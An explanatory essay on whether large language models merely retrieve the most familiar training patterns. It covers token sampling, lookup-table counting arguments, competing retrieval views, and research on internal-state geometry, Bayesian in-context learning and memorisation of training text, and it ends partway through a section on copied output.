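# Do language models retrieve the most familiar pattern from their training?

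## What does it mean to say that a model retrieves the most familiar pattern?

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, as do the software agents that companies build. Because the training consists of predicting existing text, people often describe everything these systems do afterwards as a kind of recall. In this view, the prompt (the text a user types in) directs the model to some part of what it has learned, and the model produces the most familiar continuation. Some people conclude that even long and complex output is only pattern-following and should not count as genuine behaviour.

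Well-informed researchers hold different versions of this view, but the differences are easy to miss because the researchers use the same vocabulary. Understanding these differences requires some knowledge of how a model produces a reply.

### From prompt to reply

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English words are often single tokens, while words in other languages tend to be split into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a sequence, and these probabilities make up the next-token distribution. In the textbook's example, the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after the words "So long and thanks for". The program picks one token, adds it to the text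 and runs the model again. If it picks "all", the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77. A reply of a thousand tokens takes a thousand rounds, and each round depends on the prompt and everything the model has written so far.

To get from text to probabilities, the model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. A stack of layers then revises that vector, drawing in information from the earlier tokens. The model's internal state at a given layer is the vector that represents the text so far. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two models, the larger of which has 61 layers and uses vectors of 7,168 numbers. How each layer changes a vector depends on the model's parameters, the numbers that are adjusted in training. The larger DeepSeek model has 1.6 trillion of them.

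One can think of a vector as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Training tends to place related things near each other, so "sweet" lies closer to "honey" than to "fried". This is why people talk about "regions" of the space. The model's internal states, from the prompt to the end of the reply, form a path through the space called a trajectory.

At the last layer the model produces a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the program converts the scores into probabilities. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example with three words. After "The dog chased", the scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". Raising e to each score and dividing by the total gives probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The program then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling, so it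 picks "cat" about two times in three. A setting called temperature divides the scores before the conversion. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "cat" rises to about 0.86 (the paper's own figure, 0.90, is slightly too high), and at 2 it falls to about 0.50. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes this as the method most language models use. So a model does not always write the most probable token, and a single reply is only one of many it could have produced.

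The parameters get most of their values in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Jurafsky and Martin compare it to a parlour game in which a player guesses a passage word by word and hears the right word after each mistake. In pretraining, the network does the guessing, and after each guess the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right token more probable. The pretraining text for the larger DeepSeek model contained 33 trillion tokens. The right token can be the answer to an arithmetic problem, as in Jurafsky and Martin's example "The square root of 4 is", or a fact, as in "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is". The training objective determines which token the network should favour but not how the network arrives at it, and most of the dispute over retrieval concerns that process.

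Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. In the textbook's outline, developers first train the model on instructions paired with good responses. Next, they give it pairs of responses, one marked as better, and train it towards the better one. Finally, they use reinforcement learning on problems with a clear right answer, such as mathematics. The model then usually writes as a helpful assistant, a character that researchers call a persona. Post-training complicates any claim about familiarity because its purpose is to make some continuations more probable than ordinary text would make them. For example, developers may train a model to refuse politely when asked how to embezzle money, though a polite refusal is probably not the most common reply to that question on the web.

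Reinforcement learning has also made it normal for models to write out their working, sometimes pages of it, before they answer. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The model receives a question, produces intermediate tokens and ends with an answer marked as such. A checker tests the answer, and an update to the parameters makes sequences that end in a correct answer more likely. The procedure typically doesn't reward or punish the working itself.

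Writing out the working helps partly because a model does a fixed amount of computation in one pass through its layers, however hard the question. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, argue that a single pass therefore cannot in general carry out a search whose length depends on the problem, whereas a model that writes down partial results and reads them back can keep going. *State over Tokens* (2025) similarly argues that the written tokens carry the state of a computation from one pass to the next, but it warns against assuming that their English text describes the computation accurately. The amount of working varies greatly. On one visual puzzle, according to Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and its Deep Think variant used 138,000.

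### Why a model cannot be a lookup table

Taken literally, retrieval would mean finding the prompt in a table and reading off what comes next. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) defines the table one would need. For any string of tokens, take all the places where that string occurs in the training data, and record how often each token follows it:

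p(next token | prompt) = (times the prompt occurs followed by that token) ÷ (times the prompt occurs)

Pretraining pushes the network towards these numbers. It minimises a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the token that actually came next, averaged over the training text. The table's predictions achieve the lowest possible penalty on that text, so a network with unlimited capacity and perfect training would reproduce the table.

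But the table is nearly useless for long prompts. If a prompt occurs once in the training data, the table gives a probability of 1 to whatever followed it. If the prompt never occurs, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no prediction.

Almost every prompt longer than a few words falls into this last group. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, possible prompts of 100 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. The larger DeepSeek model has about 10^12 parameters, far too few to store a reply to each one. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with a stored reply for every possible conversation, but no physical device could store that many replies.

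Most of those 10^470 prompts are gibberish nobody will ever type, but the sensible ones still far outnumber the training tokens. Even if only two tokens were plausible at each step, there would be 2^100 sensible prompts of 100 tokens, which is about 10^30, or some 40 quadrillion for every token DeepSeek used in pretraining.

The argument is persuasive partly because Subbarao Kambhampati, a leading proponent of the retrieval view, makes it himself. In *On the role of Large Language Models in Planning*, slides for a 2024 tutorial, he calculates the table's size for the original ChatGPT, with 3,000 words of preceding text and a vocabulary of 50,000. The table would need 50,000^3000 rows, most of them full of zeros, while the network has 176 billion weights. On his account, the network compresses the table into a vastly smaller function. The function cannot keep all the zeros, so it gives some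 probability to sequences that never occurred. To do that, it has to group similar sequences together, and he calls the result generalisation.

The counting argument above does not rule out that a model memorises much of its training text, meaning that it can reproduce the text exactly or almost exactly. At two bytes per token, 33 trillion tokens take up 66 terabytes, while 1.6 trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 3.2 terabytes. The whole text will not fit in raw form, but text compresses well, and many passages could survive word for word. Memorisation alone is not enough to answer a new prompt, though. A retrieval account must also explain how the model determines which stored material is relevant to a prompt that matches none of it, and how it turns that material into a reply that fits.

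### What proponents think the model retrieves

Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who works on automated planning, uses "retrieval" in a looser sense. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) wrote that language models are good at "universal approximate retrieval". The tutorial slides explain the phrase by comparing language models with databases and search engines. A database returns the records that match a query exactly, and a search engine returns unaltered records that resemble the query. A language model generates the most likely completion of the prompt, word by word, and that completion need not match any record. He thinks this explains both the models' apparent creativity and their tendency to make false claims.

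Kambhampati calls this process retrieval, even though nothing comes back unaltered, because of what it cannot do. The web holds basic facts and also many of their consequences, which people have already worked out. A model that reproduces such a consequence looks as though it has reasoned. He compares it to the old interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidate to hear it had to think, but once the question was in every preparation guide, a good answer showed mainly that the candidate had read the guide.

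His second argument is about speed. A model takes the same time to produce each token whether the question is trivial or undecidable, meaning that no general procedure can settle questions of its kind. He concludes that a system that answers both equally fast cannot be solving the hard one. This argument is sound for a single token, and it agrees with what Nwadike and colleagues say about the limits of a single pass. It is much weaker for a model that writes thousands of tokens of working first, since the total computation can then grow with the problem.

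Kambhampati discusses such models in the later paper with Valmeekam and others. He accepts as "beyond dispute" that intermediate tokens improve performance, but argues that they shouldn't be read as a record of thought. He describes the training as compiling the checker's verdicts into the model's parameters. He speculatively suggests treating the intermediate tokens as additions to the prompt that make a correct completion more likely, whether or not they make sense to a human reader. In this account, the prompt still steers the model to its answer, but the model extends the prompt itself.

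Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, more gently described language models as "dream machines" in a December 2023 remark that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reproduced. The prompt starts the dream, and the model's "hazy recollection of its training documents" guides it, usually to a useful result. People call the output a hallucination when it is false, but on Karpathy's view the same process produces all of the model's output. His emphasis is less on the absence of guarantees, which Kambhampati stresses, than on the model recalling a blend of many documents with the details blurred.

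In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy attributed the haze to compression, because training packs some 15 trillion tokens into a network of a few billion parameters. Patel had just said that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits for each token of training text. It stores about 320 kilobytes, some 35 million times as much, for each token in the context window, which is the text directly available to the model as it writes. Karpathy likened the context window to working memory and the parameters to something one read a year ago. He said that a model asked about a book will give a roughly right answer, but a much better one if the chapter is pasted in.

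That comparison already fits poorly with the dream metaphor, because a model that answers well from a chapter it has just received for the first time is not recalling the chapter from training. Karpathy went further in the same interview and said that pretraining does two unrelated things: the network picks up knowledge, and it also builds "little circuits and algorithms" by absorbing the regularities of the text. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the algorithms, because he thinks models rely on the knowledge too much and do badly when a task departs from what the internet contains. Although the "dream" metaphor is his, he believes the network contains procedures as well as recollections.

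François Chollet, who designed a well-known series of puzzles for testing machine intelligence, makes the procedures central. *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (Chollet, 2023) starts from a discovery about word2vec, a simple language model from 2013 that assigned a vector to each word. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gave a point close to "queen", though nobody had trained the model to do this. The step from "man" to "woman" was a fixed direction in the space that worked as an operation on many words. Chollet proposes that large language models contain millions of far more complicated operations, which he calls vector programs.

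Chollet treats a prompt as a query to a database of programs. In a request to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, the words "rewrite this in the style of" locate the program, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs. The model fetches the program and runs it. The database is continuous, so a slightly different wording fetches a slightly different program. A point between two stored programs yields something in between, which may be useful or nonsense. Chollet says this is why people have to search for a wording that works. He argues that if the model understood the request, "rewrite" and "rephrase" would work equally well. This argument isn't conclusive, because people also respond differently to different wordings of the same question. He presents the database as one of several useful mental models.

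Chollet has since revised this view. Each puzzle in his ARC-AGI test shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle follows a different rule. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet summed up the older models as "memorize, fetch, apply" and reported that GPT-3 scored zero and GPT-4o 5%. OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model trained partly on the public examples, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times the computation. He concluded that o3, unlike the older models, could search through possible chains of reasoning and recombine known operations into a new program for the puzzle at hand. Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that passing the test means "you're finally looking at something that isn't pure memorized skill". By January 2026, Chollet and colleagues had concluded that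 reasoning models show some real ability to adapt, but that their reasoning still depends on how well the training text covers the subject, which they think is not true of human reasoning.

The three pictures lead to different predictions about how a model will add 3,847 and 5,926. If it retrieves text, it will be right only if that sum was in the training data. If it retrieves a blend, its answer should be a four-digit number of about the right size with some digits wrong. If it retrieves a procedure for addition and runs it on these two numbers, it will answer 9,773, and it will add nearly any other pair of numbers correctly too.

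In the last case, the word "retrieval" adds little. A pocket calculator also fetches a stored procedure and applies it, and nobody says that it recalls its answers. It therefore helps to define retrieval narrowly, as producing an answer by recalling stored content rather than deriving it from the details of the question. The prompt may only resemble the stored content, and the content may come back blended and reworded, but the answer has to come from the store. By this standard, the models Kambhampati described in 2024 and Karpathy's dream retrieve their answers, while Chollet's vector programs retrieve a method and use it to derive the answer.

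### Four claims in one description

The everyday version of the account runs together four statements, and any of them could be true while others are false.

1. The region claim: the prompt selects a region of the model's internal space, and that region shapes what comes next.
2. The recall claim: what follows is recalled, and not derived from the details of the question.
3. The familiarity claim: among the possible continuations, the most familiar one wins.
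4. The genuineness claim: the result is therefore not genuine behaviour.

To be informative, the region claim has to mean that prompts asking for the same kind of thing put the network into nearby internal states even when their wording differs, and that the location of the state affects the reply. Any prompt puts the network into some internal state, so that alone would be trivial. The computer scientist Vishal Misra's "Bayesian manifold" is a mathematical version of the idea. The claim would be weakened if two wordings of one request produced states no closer together than those of two unrelated requests, or if researchers could shift a model's state from one region to another without changing its output. Even if the claim holds, it does not support the recall claim, because a model that stored programs, as Chollet describes, would also need the prompt to locate the right one.

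Some questions can only be answered by recall. Nwadike and colleagues give the example of a test item asking for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", and someone who had never seen that name could not work it out. The claim that a model retrieves the most familiar pattern is interesting only when the answer could also be derived. Even then, a correct answer does little to show which method the model used, since both can produce it. Nwadike and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen ten thousand can probably treat the next as routine.

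Success that depends on details the training text could not have supplied would count against the recall claim. Researchers can look for it with a paired test, which uses two nearly identical prompts with different right answers. A model that recalls the familiar problem should give the familiar answer to both. They can also look for intermediate results inside the network, alter one, and see whether the answer changes as a real calculation would require. Kambhampati's own planning tests instead make recall harder by renaming the objects in a familiar problem.

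Evidence against recall is not automatically evidence for step-by-step reasoning. Kambhampati's slides give the example of a large set of logic puzzles, each a list of conditions on some variables, where the task is to say whether all the conditions can hold at once. A learner could discover a method for solving such puzzles, but he thinks it would more probably notice that puzzles with few conditions per variable nearly always have a solution and those with many nearly never do, with a sharp boundary between. A learner that uses this ratio gets new puzzles right without having stored or solved them. Nwadike and colleagues have a category for such cases between memorisation and reasoning. They call it comprehension, and it covers learned associations that survive rewording but involve no search.

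The claim about familiarity is the most at risk of being empty, because it cannot be false if "familiar" means whatever the model rates as probable. Researchers have to measure familiarity separately, by counting how often a pattern or its close variants occurred in training. They also have to choose which pattern to count. Overall frequency is the wrong measure, since Charles Darwin's name is surely more common in English text than Cao Xueqin's, but a model that named Darwin as the author of *Dream of the Red Chamber* would be broken. Counting only what followed the exact question is better, but a longer prompt may never have appeared in training, which leaves nothing to count, as in the empty rows of the lookup table. Any usable measure falls between these two, and different choices can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

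The fairest test uses questions with several correct answers, so that accuracy does not affect which one the model chooses. Researchers can check whether the answer the model gives most often is also the most common in the training text. If the model regularly favored rarer answers, or if frequency did not predict its preferences at all, the claim would be wrong. Researchers need the probabilities of the answers or many samples, because a single reply may be unrepresentative. They also need to decide how to account for post-training, since an answer that is rare on the web may be common in the examples from which the model learned to be an assistant.

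The genuineness claim differs from the first three because it is inferred from them. The inference needs a premise that people seldom state, which is that behaviour produced by recalling familiar patterns is not genuine. Chess counts against this premise, since a master who plays twelve moves of a memorised opening is really playing chess. Whether an observation could refute the genuineness claim depends on what "genuine" requires. If it requires that the behaviour adjust to circumstances absent from training, or that it recur outside the test where it was first seen, then experiments can find a model that meets the standard. If it requires that the model have subjective experience, the frequency of a phrase in the training data is almost no evidence either way.

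## Does a prompt lead to a particular region of the model's internal space?

Part of the region claim follows from the arithmetic of the last layer. When the model has processed a prompt, it takes the vector at the final token, h, and compares it with a stored vector w for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying h and w entry by entry and adding up the products (written w · h) gives that token's score. The softmax formula turns the scores into the next-token distribution:

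p(token i | prompt) = exp(wᵢ · h ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h ÷ T)

T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The prompt enters the formula only through h. Two prompts that produce nearly the same h therefore lead to nearly the same probabilities, even if they are worded differently.

But h determines only one token. To produce later tokens, the layers also use the vectors they computed for every earlier token, through a mechanism called attention. The formula also doesn't determine where prompts end up, so the rest of the claim about regions needs experiments.

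### Movement through the layers

The model's vectors change from layer to layer while it works on one token, and from token to token as the text grows. Researchers call both kinds of change a "trajectory", but a finding about one doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, tracked how the vector for a passage's last token changes from layer to layer. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into several thousand passages of 50 tokens and ran each through GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. The vectors' paths through the layers formed a tight bundle instead of spreading out through the space. When the researchers kept only the 256 directions in which the vectors varied most at each layer, the next-token distribution differed from the original about a tenth as much as the distributions for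 unrelated passages differ from each other.

A fairly simple equation predicts where a vector will be some layers later:

x(t + τ) = R(t + τ) Λ(t, τ) R(t)ᵀ x(t) + ε

Here x(t) is the vector after layer t, R is a rotation and Λ is a stretch. The researchers calculated the rotations and stretches from the whole bundle, so they are the same for every passage. The last term, ε, is random noise drawn from a bell curve, and its variance grows by about 20% per layer in GPT-2. The model itself has no such noise, since the same prompt always takes the same path through the layers. The noise stands for everything about an individual passage that the equation leaves out. A classifier trained to tell predicted positions from real ones did little better than chance.

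The pattern held in Llama 2, Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models, except in the last layer of the three newer models. It was absent from a copy of GPT-2 with random parameters, so training must produce it.

This is weaker support for the region claim than it may seem. All the passages follow the common path, and strings of random tokens follow a similar one beside it. A path that nearly all text shares cannot distinguish a request for a poem from a request for a sum. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that the meaning lies in each passage's deviation from the average, which their equation treats as noise.

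### Movement from token to token

A later experiment supports the region claim much better because the researchers knew what the location should represent. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's next-token distribution closely matched that curve. The model's internal states lay along smooth, curved lines, with one line ordered by the bell curve's average, from 300 to 700, and another by its spread.

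The researchers then changed the source's average from 300 to 700 after the first 1,000 numbers. The centre of the model's predictions soon moved to the new average. Their spread widened at first and took about 300 tokens to return to the correct width. The model's internal state moved from one part of the space to the other along a path that matched these changes in its predictions.

They also moved the state directly, halfway from the position for 300 to the position for 700. Moving it in a straight line centred the predictions on 500 but spread them far too widely. Following the curve kept the spread much closer to the right value. The output therefore depends on both the state's location and the shape of the surface.

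No training text is likely to contain those thousand random numbers in that order. The model may well have learned about bell curves in training, but it had to estimate this list's average and spread from the prompt. The location represents those estimates, so it makes little sense to think of it as the address of a stored passage.

Goodfire, which ran the number experiment, also reports a similar pattern in ordinary prose. *Meandering on Manifolds* (2026) tracks Llama 3.1 8B's internal states through short stories. The states at the ends of sentences lie on a curved surface arranged by emotion, and each story traces a path over it as the mood changes. This evidence is only correlational, because the study read the states without altering them.

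### Familiarity as a starting weight

If a location can represent an estimate, the prompt may do more than select a place to recall from. Vishal Misra of Columbia University has developed this idea with several colleagues. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Dalal and Misra (2024) start from the impossibly large lookup table. They propose that the model finds the known vectors closest to the prompt's vector and takes their next-token distributions as a first estimate, called the prior. It then revises this estimate, using the prompt as evidence.

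This is Bayesian inference, the standard rule for updating probabilities. Applied to a language model, it gives:

p(next | prompt) = Σ_z p(next | prompt, z) × p(z | prompt)

Each z is a task or situation that the text might belong to. Researchers call z latent because it need not appear in the prompt. The model's prediction is an average of what it would predict under each z, weighted by how probable that z is given the prompt.

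Suppose a prompt lists film reviews, each with a label. In the familiar task, warm reviews are usually labelled "positive", but 20% are labelled "negative" because of sarcasm or mistakes. In a rare task, someone has swapped the labels, so 80% of warm reviews are labelled "negative". Before any examples appear, the familiar task has a probability of 0.95 and the swapped task 0.05, so the odds of the swapped task are 1 to 19. Each warm review labelled "negative" multiplies those odds by four.

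| Warm reviews labelled "negative" so far | Odds of swapped to familiar | Probability of the swapped task | Probability that the next warm review gets "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 4 to 19 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 16 to 19 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 64 to 19 | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The last column is the sum in the formula. After three examples it is 0.77 × 0.8 + 0.23 × 0.2, or 0.66. The familiar task starts with a large advantage but loses it after three examples. If it had started at 0.999, the swapped task would have needed five examples to overtake it. On this reading, familiarity is a starting weight, which matters most when the prompt contains little evidence against the familiar task.

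The strength of the model's prior, meaning the starting weight it gives each label, also matters. In an example from Dalal and Misra, one label starts at 0.968 and its rival at 0.032. With a weak prior, three contrary examples raise the rival to 0.909. With a prior ten times as strong, the same examples raise it only to 0.508. They suggest that larger models have weaker priors and therefore adapt faster, but they chose these numbers for illustration and did not measure them in a model.

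The researchers also tested Llama 3 on a private notation for cricket statistics that was not in its training data. After a few examples, the model translated a new question into the notation correctly and with high confidence. But when they removed the only example showing how to write "defeat", the model used the nearest match in the examples and translated "highest losing team total" with the code for losing the coin toss. So the same process can adapt to a new notation and also produce a confident error when a needed example is missing.

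The Bayesian reading also predicts that, if each example multiplies the odds by a similar amount, the probability of the new task should rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) found such S-shaped curves in Llama-3.1-8B in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, although each further example counted for somewhat less than the one before. Pushing the model's internal state in a chosen direction shifted the curve, much as a different prior would. One formula predicted both effects, including for strengths of push that the researchers had not used to fit it. Moving the state to another location therefore acted like changing the odds between tasks, which connects the two pictures.

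### How closely models follow the rule

Nobody can calculate the right probabilities for ordinary English, so a strict test needs artificial puzzles. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with about 2.7 million parameters each. In one puzzle, every sequence used a new secret code that paired each of 20 inputs with a different one of 20 outputs. After 12 pairs, 8 outputs remain, so the right prediction for a new input gives each a probability of one eighth, which is an uncertainty of 3 bits. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible codes, far too many to memorise. On 2,000 new codes, the model's uncertainty differed from the correct value by 0.003 bits on average.

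That puzzle is easy because the model can solve it by crossing off the used outputs. In a harder one, a process moved at random among five hidden states and emitted a symbol at each step. The prompt supplied the rules, which were new each time, and the model had to keep updating the probability of each state. Its error was 0.000075 bits on sequences of 20 steps, the length used in training, and 0.029 bits at 50 steps. The error grew smoothly beyond the training length, which suggests that the model had learned a procedure it could repeat rather than a separate answer for each position. A network of similar size without attention had an error of about 0.4 bits on this puzzle and 1.85 bits on the codes.

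A theorem in the same paper explains why training pushes a network this way. The predictor with the lowest average penalty is the Bayesian sum, in which each task's starting weight is how often it came up in training. Familiarity therefore has an exact meaning in these experiments. For a model trained on the web, nobody has a list of the tasks or a count of how often each one came up.

The small models had no stored answer to recall, but they had been trained on thousands of puzzles of the same kind. Their results are good evidence that a transformer can learn a general procedure, but weaker evidence about how a model trained on ordinary text behaves.

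*Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) therefore looked for the same geometry in ordinary models. In the puzzle models, the vectors that attention passes between tokens in the last layer lay almost along a single line, ordered by how uncertain the model was. The researchers expected prompts about a single subject to bring the vectors in ordinary models closer to this shape. They measured this as the share of the vectors' variation that falls along the two directions in which they vary most.

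The abstract presents the squeeze as general, but the detailed results are mixed. When the researchers used only mathematics prompts, the share rose from 51.4% to 73.6% in Llama-3.2-1B, but it barely changed in Phi-2 (60.6% to 63.5%) and was above 99% either way in Pythia-410M. The paper also reports large squeezes in Pythia-12B and Mistral-7B, but only in round figures, and it gives conflicting numbers for some models in different sections. The researchers conclude that a model has a repertoire of such surfaces and that the prompt determines which is active. This is the most developed version of the region claim, but their measurements support it unevenly.

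They also gave the models up to eight labelled words and compared the models' uncertainty with the Bayesian answer. Uncertainty fell as examples accumulated, even when the researchers replaced words with unrelated tokens, but not when they shuffled the labels. So the models were responding to the evidence and not just to the wording. But the errors of 0.31 to 0.44 bits were large, since complete uncertainty between two labels is only one bit.

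Finally, the researchers tested whether the model uses the line ordered by uncertainty. They removed it from five layers of Pythia-410M at once, and the model's estimates of uncertainty got worse by less than 1%. They concluded that the line is a by-product of the calculation and does not carry it out. In the number experiment, by contrast, moving the state did change the predictions. A neat arrangement of internal states therefore doesn't establish that the arrangement affects the output.

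### One prompt, two answers

Even when a prompt's location in the model's internal space matters, it doesn't determine the whole reply. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) tested 61 prompts on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, sampling 20 replies to each at a temperature of 0.7. For 27 of the prompts, the model gave at least two correct and two false answers. This happened with 13 of the 14 prompts that had a false premise, such as one beginning "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe".

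Repeated runs of a prompt start from the same internal state and differ only in which tokens the program randomly picks. In 23 of the 25 prompts analysed, the correct and false runs separated right after the first token. The starting state still predicted how often a prompt would produce false answers, with a correlation of 0.776.

Akarlar then swapped internal states between runs of the same prompt. Putting a state from a run with a false answer into a run with a correct one made the answer false in up to 87.5% of trials, depending on the layer. The reverse swap corrected a false answer in at most 33.3% of trials, compared with 10.4% when the model tried again. Akarlar concludes that the model easily enters the states that lead to false answers but has difficulty leaving them.

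The swaps suggest that the internal state influences the rest of the reply, but the evidence for a trap is weaker. If only about a tenth of fresh attempts were correct, a disturbed run might tend to end in a false answer whichever state was inserted. Putting an unrelated state into a correct run would have tested this, but none of the controls did so. Each layer had only 24 trials, and the headline figures come from the best of 28 layers.

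### Is the space smooth?

Much of this work assumes that internal states lie on smooth surfaces, where a small step leads to a similar place. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested this assumption for token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. On a smooth surface with d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r of a point should grow in proportion to r^d. On a log-log plot, this growth is a straight line with slope d. A sudden change in slope means that the surface has a sharp point, a pinch or a very tight bend.

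The researchers found statistically significant changes in slope around some tokens in all four models they tested: GPT-2, Llemma-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Many of these tokens were word fragments. The researchers argue that replacing a word with a near-synonym could therefore change the reply more than expected. They prove that these irregularities can carry through to the output under certain conditions. They did not measure how much these replacements change the models' replies.

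The finding is compatible with the smooth curves in the number experiment, because the test applies to the vectors at the start, while the curves describe states after many layers of processing. It is also compatible with the claim that a prompt leads to a particular region, since an irregular space can still have regions. It is more of a problem for accounts that rely on blending neighbouring vectors, because where the space is irregular, nearby vectors may not reliably indicate what the model will do. Dalal and Misra assume that a vector halfway between two others gives the average of their distributions, and Chollet's continuous database of programs relies on a similar idea.

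### What a location leaves open

The evidence supports a modest version of the idea that a prompt leads to a particular region. A model's internal states can represent the kind of text it is processing and quantities it has estimated from the prompt, and changing those states can change the output in predictable ways. This helps explain why a few examples can redirect a model and why one prompt can lead to different answers, but it does not establish that the model retrieves anything.

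Different prompts almost always lead to different points in the model's internal space. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, under standard assumptions about training, two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same final state. They found no exceptions in billions of comparisons across six models. They also built an algorithm that recovers the full prompt from the states at one layer by trying candidate tokens at each position until one produces a match. The model therefore preserves the difference between an unusual question and the nearest familiar one, but it may still fail to use that difference, since a tiny change in a vector can have almost no effect on the output probabilities.

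Knowing that similar inputs lead to similar internal states does not tell us whether a program works out its answers or looks them up. Any program that always responds to the same input in the same way has a definite internal state for each input. A program that sorts lists passes through similar states when it receives similar lists, but it works out the order each time. A program that looks up the answers in a file has definite states too.

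The Bayesian formula also doesn't specify how the model produces its answer. The term p(z | prompt) describes how the model identifies a task, such as adding 3,847 and 5,926, and p(next | prompt, z) is the prediction once the task is known. The formula is equally valid whether the model remembers the sum or calculates it.

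## How much of a model's output can be traced to its training text?

If a model recalls its answers, they should be traceable to the training text. The most obvious sign would be a reply that copies a document word for word. A reply that is new as a whole could still follow from how often short word sequences appear in the training data, or depend on a few particular documents. Researchers have tested each possibility, often on models whose training data is public.

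### How much a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage capacity by training models on random strings. Nothing in a random string helps predict the next token, so a model can beat chance only on strings it has memorised. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

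At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits. Meta trained its Llama 3 model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, or 520 tokens per bit, far too many to store even in compressed form. The larger DeepSeek model would have six tokens per bit, if the rate holds at a thousand times the size of any model in the study. Other methods give lower capacities. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter, based on made-up facts, and a test with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.8 bits.

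With real text, Morris and colleagues had to separate memorisation from general knowledge. A model that gives the 31-digit value of 2^100 may have memorised the number or calculated it. So they counted a text as memorised only to the extent that the model predicted it better than a larger model trained on much more data. Once the training set exceeded a model's capacity, the model retained less about individual texts and got better at predicting new ones.

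But models don't spread their capacity evenly over the training text. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted the passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%. This is a strict test, because reaching 0.1% over 50 tokens requires a model to give each correct token a probability of about 87% on average.

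Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B reproduced almost all of the first Harry Potter book when given the book's first few words. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 76.8% of the same book from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3, but most of their experiments with other books and models recovered 10% or less. Models probably memorise famous books more easily because the web contains many copies and quotations of them.

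### How much of ordinary output is copied

These experiments show what training text a model can reproduce when someone tries to extract it. To find out how much models copy in ordinary use, researchers compare the models' replies with the training data. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose full training data is public. The tool searches trillions of tokens and highlights passages of a reply that appear word for word in that data, taking about 4.5 seconds on average.

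How much of a model's output counts as copied depends heavily on the minimum length of a match. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) found that nearly every sequence of fewer than four tokens in the models' output also occurred in the training data, but almost none of more than six tokens did. A short match is therefore weak evidence of copying, since two people writing about the weather will also share many three-word phrases.

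In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google everyday tasks such as writing a travel blog post or explaining a concept. Depending on the model, between 7% and 15% of the text lay inside strings of at least 50 characters, or about eight words, that also appeared online. Explanatory writing had at least three times as much overlap as creative writing. About 2.5% of replies contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000.

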